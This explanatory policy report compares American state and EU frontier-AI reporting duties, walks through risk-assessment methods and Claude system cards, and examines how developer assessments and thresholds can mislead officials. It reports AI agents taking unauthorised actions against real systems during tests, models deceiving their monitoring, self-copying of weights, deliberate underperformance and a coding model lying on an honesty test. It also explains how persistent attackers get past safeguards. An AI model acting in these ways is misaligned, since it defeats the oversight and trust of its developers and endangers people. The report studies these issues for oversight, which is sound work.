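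A developer must report a model that deceives it in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured. This requirement applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The provision gives officials their best chance of an early warning, although the developer has to notice the deception first.

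The definition might exclude many incidents like those reported recently. Schwab and colleagues note that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers described AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute counted 19 such events across ten evaluation runs. Under the state laws, a developer would probably not have to report an agent that broke into an outside company's computers but injured nobody and did not deceive the developer. Schwab and colleagues also cite Gomez and colleagues, who compared SB 53 with the EU Act and found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to count.

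Deadlines under the EU code depend on the type of harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The five-day category includes theft of a model's weights and a model copying its own weights out of the company, whether or not anyone has been hurt. This makes the European rule on theft much stricter than the American ones, even though New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter.

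The state laws allow for a future federal system. California and New York may let a developer meet the incident-reporting duty by complying with an equivalent or stricter federal rule, though in New York the developer would still have to send copies of its reports to DIGIT. Illinois would let a developer comply with a federal rule in place of the state's whole law, but only if that rule also required independent audits.

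### One model's paperwork, month by month

A hypothetical developer had $2 billion in revenue in 2026 and has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, which is three times the state threshold and 30 times the EU's. The company starts using the model internally on January 4, 2027, and releases it in the United States and Europe on March 15. It operates in all three states, has signed the EU code, files its California summaries at the end of each calendar quarter, and has not arranged a different schedule elsewhere.

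| Date | Document | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, within two weeks of knowing that training will pass 10^25 operations | Notification that the model meets the EU threshold | European Commission |
| Within about five weeks of that notification | Full safety framework | EU AI Office |
| In place by January 1, 2027 | Published safety framework | The public, under California and New York law |
| By January 1, 2027 | Disclosure statements | DIGIT in New York; Emergency Management Agency in Illinois |
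| January 4, 2027 | Nothing due when internal use begins | Nobody |
| By March 15, 2027 | Transparency report with risk summaries | The public, under all three state laws |
| By March 15, 2027 | Model Report | EU AI Office |
| March 31, 2027 | Internal-use summary | Cal OES |
| About April 1, 2027 | Internal-use summary, if the three months run from the law's start date | Emergency Management Agency in Illinois |
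| April 30, 2027 | Internal-use summary for January to March | DIGIT in New York |
| July 30, 2027 | Internal-use summary for April to June | DIGIT in New York |
| By about September 15, 2027 | Updated Model Report, if the model is still among the company's most capable | EU AI Office |
| From January 1, 2028 | Published framework under Illinois law, and yearly independent audits | The public; Illinois officials receive a redacted audit report |

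The company uses the model for ten weeks before any state document about its risks is due. During that time, it might rely on the model to write large amounts of code or to help design the next one. The public transparency report then comes out before any of the three agencies receives its confidential summary, even though the confidential channel is meant for sensitive early information. California might receive the information sooner under a different filing cycle. For example, a company that filed at the end of January would have to include any assessment it had completed by then.

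The confidential channel becomes more valuable if the company postpones the release. If it kept the model inside the company until September, Cal OES would receive summaries at the end of March and June, the Illinois agency around the start of April and July, and DIGIT at the end of April and July. Unless an incident occurred, these would be the only documents about the model's risks that state law required before its release.

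An incident could also require the company to report sooner. If on February 10 it discovered that the model had been deceiving its monitoring system in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk, it would have to tell New York and Illinois by February 13 and California by February 25.

Much of this paperwork would draw on a single risk assessment. The company could reuse the same tests in its transparency report, its internal-use summaries and its Model Report. It would still have to track different recipients and dates. Officials in New York could also learn of an incident almost two weeks before those in California, where many of the developers are based.

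### Models that stay inside the company

The hypothetical developer always intended to release its model. A company that never releases its model never has to produce a transparency report, because deployment triggers that requirement. Officials must then rely on the internal-use summaries, which have several gaps.

The duty covers a summary of "any assessment", so a company that has made none may have nothing to file, as under the Biden administration's order on test results. The state laws partly close this gap by requiring a large developer to describe in its framework how it assesses the risks of internal use, and to follow that framework. A company that has promised quarterly assessments breaks the law if it skips one, but officials will find it harder to show that an assessment is missing if the company has promised only to assess models "as appropriate".

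The laws also leave "internal use" undefined. A catastrophic risk can arise from the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, but the confidential summary covers only risk from use. A company might decide that a finished model is too dangerous even for its own staff to use, and store the weights. The weights could still be stolen, but the company could argue that a stored model isn't in use and leave it out of the summary.

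More basically, officials do not know which internal models exist. The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois identify the company, its offices, its major owners and its contact people, but the laws do not require them to list the company's models. California has no registration requirement. If a company used five frontier models internally and sent a summary covering only four, the agency would have no list to check it against. It would probably learn of the fifth only from an employee, an incident or the model's release.

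New York could fix this without another law. The New York State Senate text authorises DIGIT to consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could ask each large developer for a confidential list of every model above 10^26 operations, with the date training ended and whether anyone was using it. The list would be short, and developers already have to count the operations to know whether the law applies to them.

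The EU begins from a better position because companies must notify the Commission about individual models. They must do so within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, which can be before training ends. But the notification mainly establishes that the model meets the threshold, and it is not a risk assessment. It is also disputed whether the Act covers a model that the company never intends to sell.

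On a narrow reading, the Act does not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, however capable the model is. The Act's wording supports this reading because it applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market and exempts research, testing and development before that point.

Supporters of a broader reading cite the Act's preamble, which says the duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, and if that use does not affect people's rights. This implies that some internal use does fall under the Act. A model that filters every customer request, or writes the code that keeps a commercial chatbot running, might well be essential to a service. The Act also calls for companies to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, which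 begins well before its release.

The broader reading seems convincing for a model that helps run a product sold in Europe. It is weaker for a model used only to design future models, since the link to any product is indirect and the research exemption fits more naturally. Many safety researchers worry most about this kind of model, because a company could use it to make rapid progress that outsiders cannot see. The three American states' laws cover this case more clearly than the EU's rules do, though they require much less detail.

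### Reporting duties in other countries

Few other governments impose a comparable duty. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the laws, guidance and strategies in force or proposed by July 30, 2026 in 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU. They recorded provisions on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses and incident reporting, and noted where they had confirmed there were none. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU placed a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models.

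The results come from a working paper that counts a minor guideline and a major statute equally, but the pattern is clear enough to matter. Eleven jurisdictions had at least one provision in every area, though only five had more than one in each. Where governments did impose duties, they usually placed them on the businesses that use AI, and reports often went through channels set up for other purposes. About four-fifths of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI. A bank regulator, for instance, may hear about an AI failure at a bank but have no right to see the model developer's risk assessment.

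These countries might benefit from documents that developers write for California or Brussels, but Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about how far that benefit will spread. Some argue that a company can sell the same model everywhere and supply detailed documents only where the law requires them, since paperwork is easy to vary between markets. Others argue that the EU code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that a company is unlikely to build a less safe version for each country outside Europe.

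Both could be right, because a safeguard can apply in countries that don't receive the report on it. Training a model to refuse to help with pathogens will usually protect users in Brazil as well as in France. But the Model Report on how well this works goes to the AI Office, and a Brazilian official has no right to see it. The American transparency report contains less, but anyone can read it.

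## How a developer assesses the risk of a model

The American state laws largely let developers choose how to assess risk. The most detailed official template is the safety and security chapter of Europe's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues. Under it, a company identifies the risks of a model, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is unacceptable, the company has to add safeguards and assess the model again.

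A company that signs the code must complete this process before it places a model on the market. It also runs lighter checks during development, such as automated tests whenever training passes a certain amount of computation, and looks more closely if the results are worrying. The process has eight steps, although the code groups them differently.

| Step | Input | Output | Judgement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
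| Choose the harms | Legal requirements, past incidents, knowledge of similar models | A list of risks to assess | Which harms are plausible and severe enough to include |
| Write scenarios | A risk and information about likely attackers | A path from the model to the harm | Which obstacles hold attackers back today |
| Set capability thresholds | The scenarios | Levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards | How much help is too much |
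| Test the model | A version with few or no safeguards, plus tools and expert testers | Scores and records of what the model did | Whether testers brought out the most it can do |
| Test the safeguards | The protected model and people trying to defeat its protections | Failure rates and known ways around the safeguards | Whether the testers resemble real attackers |
| Estimate residual risk | All the results, plus information about the outside world | A category, score or probability | How well test results predict harm |
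| Decide on release | The estimate and the company's own criteria | Release, restriction, delay or cancellation | How large a safety margin to leave |
| Write the report | The results and the reasons for the decision | A system card, Model Report or summary | What readers need in order to check the conclusion |

### Choosing harms, scenarios and thresholds

The company looks for risks beyond the four named in the code by reviewing incidents and near misses, what it knows about similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office. Its testing must also be partly open-ended, because testers who only check for known dangers are unlikely to find unexpected abilities.

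The company then uses scenarios to turn a general fear into something it can test. For a biological weapon, a scenario might describe a person with an undergraduate science degree who has to choose a pathogen, obtain it, produce it and release it. The company asks where such people usually fail and whether the model would help them there. If most of them fail at practical laboratory work, a model that can work out why an experiment went wrong could help them a lot, whereas reciting textbook facts would add little. Samwald and colleagues require "appropriate" scenarios but let the company decide how many to use and how detailed to make them.

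The code is stricter about thresholds. The company must define measurable levels of ability for each of the four named risks, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of its models has reached. This gives the AI Office some advance notice, although the company's forecast may be wrong.

Deciding where to set a threshold can be hard. Suppose 25 of 100 novices complete a planning exercise with a search engine, and 40 of another 100 complete it with the model. The difference is probably not due to chance, so the model helps. But a statistical test cannot show whether 15 extra successes per hundred amount to "significant" help with a weapon. A company should decide this before it sees the results, because afterward it will be tempted to put the threshold just above them.

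### Testing what the model can do

Developers combine several kinds of test because each has a different weakness. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports results from multiple-choice questions about biology, long virology tasks, questioning by experts, and a test of whether the model could help someone evade the screening of DNA orders. It also reports uplift trials, which compare what people achieve with and without the model. Multiple-choice questions are easy to run and repeat, but they are a weak measure of practical skill. Uplift trials are closer to real use, but they require many participants and cannot ethically have them make a weapon.

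The results of all these tests depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. A model that solves a problem in one attempt out of five will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time. A tester who allows only one attempt may therefore conclude that the model can't do a task, even though a user who kept trying and could recognise a correct answer would eventually get one. Better instructions, more computing time and access to software tools can also raise a model's score.

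The code requires testers to be at least as good at elicitation as the attackers in the scenario, and to give the model the tools it is likely to have in use. Testers should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, since they could otherwise mistake a refusal for inability. They also need engineers who can find software bugs that lower the scores. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, including time to design the tests and analyse the results.

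Even a well-funded test can only establish the minimum a model is able to do. A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability, but a failure shows only that the testers could not get it to succeed with the methods and time they had. A model might also perform badly on purpose, and under the code, companies should guard against this.

### From safeguards to a release decision

Once a company finds that a model has a dangerous ability, it has to show that its safeguards will stop people from using that ability. It may train the model to refuse dangerous requests, use a second system to filter requests and answers, or reserve some functions for customers whose identity it has checked. Testers then try to defeat these safeguards, for example by disguising a request or retraining the model on a small set of new examples. Under the code, the company must also consider whether its safeguards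 will become less effective over time.

The company next estimates the residual risk and leaves a safety margin for its own mistakes. If its threshold is 50% on a set of tasks and the model scores 45%, better prompting could raise the score above 50% after release. A company with a ten-point margin would already treat the threshold as reached.

Signatories commit to releasing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but each company writes its own criteria. A company with a high tolerance for risk could follow every step and still release a model that a more cautious company would hold back. It would have to justify its criteria to the AI Office, which gives officials a chance to object.

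### What a Model Report must contain

The Model Report should allow the AI Office to follow the company's reasoning from its tests to its decision.

| Subject | What the company must provide |
|---|---|
| The model | Its design, training, abilities and different versions; its past and expected uses; the principles it should follow and the standing instructions it receives |
| Reasons for release | A detailed case that the risks are acceptable, the safety margins, the foreseeable conditions under which the case would fail, and an account of how the company made the decision |
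| Risks | How the company identified them, the results of its scenarios, and estimates that compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model |
| Tests | All relevant results, with the methods, scoring and elicitation, and comparisons with human performance where these apply |
| Samples | At least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks |
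| Safeguards and security | Each safety measure and its limitations, and the kinds of thief that the security measures should be able to stop |
| Outside work | Available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers, or the reason no outside evaluator took part |
| Future plans | How the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, and how later versions may differ |
| Wider changes | Developments that alter the risks more generally, such as a much more efficient training method |

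The random samples let officials see what a test involved and whether the scoring was sensible. Five samples are too few to check the score itself, so the AI Office would need to use its power to ask for more. If testers had marked one answer in ten wrongly, a random set of five would include none of those errors about 59% of the time.

Knowing what would make the company's case fail may be even more useful. For example, a company might write that its conclusion depends on nobody finding a reliable way around its biology filter. Officials would then know to watch for such a workaround after release.

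### Claude Opus 5.5 and chemical and biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, with a system card that covers chemical and biological weapons among other risks. The company assessed the model under its Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how it complies with California's SB 53 and the EU code.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, explains the two thresholds the company uses for these weapons. A model has reached CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It has reached CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. CB-2 concerns fewer possible attackers than CB-1, but they would have more resources and might produce a weapon for which no defence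 exists.

Anthropic has changed the wording of the higher threshold. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change, an earlier version referred to helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new test is whether a model could substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification. The new test appears harder to meet, because a model could help a team a great deal without being able to replace a world-leading specialist.

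Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 using both evaluations run with people and automated ones. The automated tests for CB-2 included designing RNA sequences and predicting whether AAV, a virus used in gene therapy, would still package genetic material after its shell was altered. These are legitimate research tasks that stand in for the skills a weapons developer might need. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

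Anthropic then compared the new model, Opus 5.5, with Mythos 5.1. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the two models differed only modestly across the company's chemical and biological evaluations. Opus 5.5 also did not improve on several of the weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1 from CB-2. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limited the model's ability to substitute for scarce human experts, so it treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

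Treating CB-1 as reached was the easier decision, because Anthropic had already done so for Opus 5, the model's predecessor, and it would have been odd to place an upgraded model in a lower category. The conclusion about CB-2 depends more heavily on the earlier judgement of Mythos 5.1, and any mistake in that judgement would carry over to Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5, published in June, had also placed that model below CB-2, but called the decision much less clear than for previous models. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

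Comparing a new model with an older one is still a reasonable method, and it avoids repeating a full assessment for every small improvement. The EU code lets a company skip some requirements, including outside evaluation, if a model scores no higher than an already assessed one on relevant benchmarks and the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepted the same approach for Opus 5, provided Anthropic had confirmed that the model's lower price and higher speed did not change the result. That condition also applies to Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) advertises it as costing 40% less to run than Opus 5, so an attacker with a fixed budget could afford more attempts.

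Anthropic also handled uncertainty differently at the two thresholds, and this choice affects the result as much as any test score does. At the lower threshold, with Opus 4, it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. At the higher threshold in 2026, it relied on its best judgement despite some uncertainty. There is a case for the later approach, since a company that treated every threshold it could not rule out as crossed might restrict models that pose little additional risk.

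### The safeguards and the outside checks

Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the publicly available versions of its Mythos-class models. These safeguards block dual-use work, which could serve both medicine and weapons, but they also block some harmless research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, but continued to bar dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology. Organisations whose research the safeguards hinder can apply to a verification programme, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (Help Net Security, 2026).

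Models in the same risk category can have different safeguards. According to thezvi, Opus 5 launched with lighter biology filters than Fable 5, even though it looked slightly better than Mythos 5 on virology. Opus 5.5 was in the same formal category as Opus 5 but received the stricter filters. An official who read only that both Opus models were "CB-1 but not CB-2" would miss this difference.

Outsiders tested Opus 5.5 before its release, and Anthropic's announcement names two of them: METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Frontier Design. METR (2026) examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, but did not set out to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold. It used five sets of tasks and had access to the model for ten business days, half the time that the EU code considers appropriate for most evaluations.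 METR worked unpaid. It wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text.

METR's findings therefore support Anthropic's conclusion about AI research but not its conclusion about biological weapons, which they don't address. Outsiders have contributed to biological tests of other Claude models. In June, for instance, Anthropic credited the Center for AI Safety with contributing to a virology test used for Mythos 5. But contributing to a test doesn't involve checking the conclusions the developer draws from it. Anthropic also ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself, so the judgement it carried over to Opus 5.5 was largely its own.

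### What a clean test result proves

Since Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help novices make known weapons, its case for releasing the model widely depends on the safeguards. If a developer tested such safeguards with 300 independent attempts to get dangerous help, and they stopped every attempt, the result would not prove that they never fail.

A safeguard that fails occasionally can easily pass 300 tests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, statisticians usually set this probability at 5% and solve for *p*. The answer is close to 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. For 300 trials, this is about 1%.

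The developer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%. If the rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty such tests would have found no failures. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show whether it is. At a rate of 1%, a million similar attempts would produce about 10,000 failures.

| Trials with no failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures this would allow in a million similar attempts |
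|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1% | About 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 300,000 | About 0.001% | About 10 |
| 3,000,000 | About 0.0001% | About 1 |

A failure here means that the model gives a harmful answer. Many such answers would be incomplete or wrong, and most people who received one could not use it to carry out an attack. Still, the table shows why a report of no failures means little unless the developer also gives the number of trials. Automated systems can run millions of trials, which human experts cannot, but they may repeat the same few tricks with different wording.

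The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If testers try 300 variations of a single trick, they learn little about other tricks, and the real upper limit on the failure rate could be much higher than 1%.

### How real attackers differ from test cases

The rule of three also assumes that future attempts will resemble the trials. This is reasonable for a machine part that fails at random, but not for an attacker, who looks for the attempts that work and repeats them.

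If one style of request in every thousand always gets past a safeguard and the other 999 never do, a tester who tries 300 styles at random has about a 74% chance of missing the weakness. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 1% on the average failure rate, and the true rate of 0.1% is within it. But an attacker who finds the style that works will succeed every time, and can post it online for others to use.

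Persistence has a similar effect even without a reliable trick. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The success rate per attempt is therefore a poor guide to how many determined people will eventually succeed.

Real attackers have a harder task than testers in some ways, because the developer can monitor its customers, close the accounts of people who keep asking about pathogens, and repair a weakness once someone reports it. A tester working with the company's permission usually faces none of these obstacles. Developers can reduce the gap between tests and real attacks by hiring skilled people to attack the safeguards, letting them adapt to what they learn, and reporting how long they took to get past the safeguards. Officials would learn more from a report that ten experts had failed after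 a month of trying than from another thousand refusals in automated tests, although another expert might still succeed with a different idea.

### Why reports rarely give the probability of harm

A developer can measure test scores and failure rates better than the other parts of a risk assessment. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, it would also have to know how many people want to cause one, how many of them would use its model, and how often the model's help would allow an attack to succeed that would otherwise have failed. The developer cannot get the first two numbers by testing the model. An experiment to measure the third would be unethical, because the participants would have to try to carry out an attack.

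Past attacks also provide little evidence for estimating the risk. Attacks on the scale that these laws address are extremely rare, and none involved the model under assessment. A developer assessing a new kind of weapon therefore has nothing comparable to the thousands of previous fires from which an insurer can estimate the risk of house fires.

Reasonable estimates can be far apart, as a rough calculation shows. It multiplies the number of serious would-be attackers each year by the share who get past the safeguards, and then by the extra chance of success that the model gives each of them. The figures below are invented.

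| | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious would-be attackers a year | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Share who get past the safeguards | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| Extra chance of success from the model's help | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Expected extra attacks a year | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 5 |

The middle estimate is one extra attack per century, and the extremes are one in 100,000 years and five a year. The extremes overstate the uncertainty, since all three inputs are unlikely to be at their highest or lowest together. But a developer that published only the middle figure would make the estimate look more precise than it is. Better testing could considerably narrow the range in the second row, but it would narrow the third less and the first almost not at all.

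For this reason most reports give categories and arguments instead. Under the EU code, companies should estimate both the probability and the severity of each harm, but they can do so in words. A company can rate a risk as "moderate", or its probability as "unlikely" and its impact as "high". In another system card, for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic described the model's help to people who could not otherwise develop chemical or biological weapons as "limited", but said it was uncertain about this.

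Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It supports this with four narrower claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments, the company's training methods and its tests, each of which rates the problem as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderately reassuring pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. For example, if a model had learned to hide its aims from testers, the test results and the good record of earlier models might both be misleading.

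An argument in words shows readers where they might disagree, but they cannot tell how much a change in wording means. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in its cybersecurity tests. That could mean the probability doubled or rose a hundredfold. Officials also cannot tell whether one company's "low" is another's "moderate", and a rating of "low" is hard to prove wrong afterwards.

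Officials who must weigh the drawbacks of a strict rule against the danger of a model need some idea of how probable the harm is, but a developer's report will rarely include this. That is a problem for the claim that reports let officials make better decisions. Officials may have to combine the developer's evidence with their own. A developer can measure how well its safeguards resist attack, but intelligence and police agencies probably know more about how many people are trying to obtain weapons that a model could help them build. If the developer reported its measured failure rates separately from its overall conclusion, officials could add what they know about attackers and make their own estimate.

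## How an assessment can mislead the officials who read it

A risk assessment can mislead officials even if every sentence in it is true, because its results depend on choices the developer made earlier, such as where to set a threshold and which tests to run. Some of the best-documented examples come from voluntary safety frameworks and predate the state laws, so they do not show that a developer broke the law.

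### Thresholds that the developer can move

When a report places a model below a capability threshold, an official needs to know what that threshold is and whether the developer has recently changed it. Anthropic changed several of its thresholds in 2026.

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic would have to add specified safeguards or pause until it could. On February 24, 2026, the company rewrote the policy and dropped the general promise to pause, but kept its existing safeguards.

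Anthropic explained the change when it announced *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It said its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Anthropic also blamed a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety, and said that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. In the policy, Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

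Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of non-binding safety goals. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* still promises to delay a "highly capable" model when the company has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, or when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. The company says it might also pause in other circumstances.

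Anthropic's old policy put pressure on the people assessing its models. It would have required a pause or slowdown if the company declared a model over one of the higher thresholds, which Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, and he expects honest reporting to be easier now that the company has dropped that requirement.

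His account gives some support to a reporting duty without an approval step, since a company has less reason to hide a danger if admitting it does not stop a release. But admitting it could still drive away customers or attract regulators, so some of the pressure to hide it would remain.

Outsiders disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken a promise. In replies to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, critics argued that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. One recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected major revisions and that such policies were meant to have escape clauses. thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believed it had broken its commitments.

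*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, confirms that the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote and says that Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was. Williams and Freund disliked the rewritten policy at first but came to see it more favourably, because they preferred honesty about the company's constraints to a promise it would not keep.

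Anthropic changed its thresholds for AI research more quietly. The lower one was for a model that could fully do the job of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later, the rewrite removed that threshold, along with Anthropic's promise that once a model crossed it, the company would make a detailed case that it had reduced the risk. The rewrite kept only a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

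Anthropic clarified the remaining threshold in April and revised it in July. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual rate, but AI tools kept it at the usual rate. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress, but the model would not have crossed the threshold under the July wording. Anthropic chose this wording because it wants to detect the start of a dramatic acceleration, and a steady overall rate is not one. This choice is defensible, but an official who read only "below the threshold" would not know that the company had made it.

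Comparing old and new versions exposes this kind of change. Anthropic makes this fairly easy by publishing a log of its revisions and marked-up copies of most of them. The state laws also require developers to justify material changes to their frameworks, but that duty may not cover the document with the most detailed promises. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher writes that Anthropic satisfied SB 53 with a separate and much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework, which has risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Gallagher was writing for The Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on such failures. Anthropic says it wants to keep its main policy focused on the most serious risks and deal with its legal obligations elsewhere.

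### Disputes about what a framework requires

A developer can also leave its threshold unchanged but dispute what crossing it requires. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that this rating also required safeguards against misalignment, meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI violated its own framework and therefore SB 53.

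OpenAI denied this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said that a model needed the extra safeguards only if it combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said that its tests had not shown such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, and that internal experts had confirmed this. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's system card.

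Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Even if OpenAI's account is right, an official who read the framework in January could not have known which safeguards the company would apply in February, because OpenAI published its clarification only when it released the model. The release would have been much easier to defend if OpenAI had first revised the framework and given its reasons. In July, experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards, this time for large-scale internal use, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026).

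A company can decide that even a clear numerical limit does not apply to a model. In August 2025 xAI, which develops the Grok models, published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher argues that the danger of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when the model acts as an agent.

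xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. A result so close to the limit is weak evidence that the model is within it. On a test with 1,000 independent questions, a model that lied exactly half the time would score 49% or lower about 27% of the time by chance.

### Harms left out of the assessment

An official who reads a careful analysis of biological weapons may not notice that the report omits nuclear ones. Anthropic's rewrite removed radiological and nuclear risks from its main policy. It also removed references to cyber operations, which the old policy had listed as under assessment but not as a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals, though they suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

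Anthropic continued to assess cyber risk and later withheld Mythos from general release because of its hacking ability. But an official who used the policy's list of risks to predict the company's next concern would have missed cyber risk, which soon mattered most.

An assessment can also cover less than officials expect because of how it defines "catastrophic risk". In its main policy, Anthropic uses the term for harms such as threats to human existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Under SB 53, a single incident of a listed kind that killed 51 people would qualify. If a developer used a definition like Anthropic's to call catastrophic risk "low", the statement might be true and still give California little information about the smaller disasters that its law covers. Anthropic notes this difference in a footnote and says it handles the legal definition in separate documents.

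Leaving out a harm is among the easier failures to detect, because an official can compare the harms in a report with those in the law and ask about any that are missing. Developers can fairly reply that a long list of remote dangers would take time away from serious ones, but they should still explain an omission in a sentence or two.

### Weak testing

If testers make too little effort to bring out a model's abilities, the report will contain a low score that looks just like a harmless model's. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation methods, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. The company said it had disclosed these gaps in an internal report and thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

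Anthropic had also promised a safety buffer, so that its tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. In one area, it had not designed the tests to establish that buffer and relied on rough predictions instead. It then replaced the fixed buffer with a more general requirement because it did not think the science of testing could support precise figures. It also dropped a rule that set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation.

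Outsiders know about these gaps because Anthropic disclosed them. A report can reveal such gaps by stating how many attempts the model had, what tools and instructions it received, and how long the testers worked. Another team can then repeat the test with more effort, although it would need access to a version of the model without safeguards. If no one does, users may discover abilities after release that the testers missed. Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which makes the results less reliable.

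### Choosing reassuring tests

A developer that tests well can still choose tests that give a reassuring answer. OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex depended on the claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but the company acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this and used substitute tests. According to Nolan, The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI may have been right about its model, but other reasonable tests might have given a different answer.

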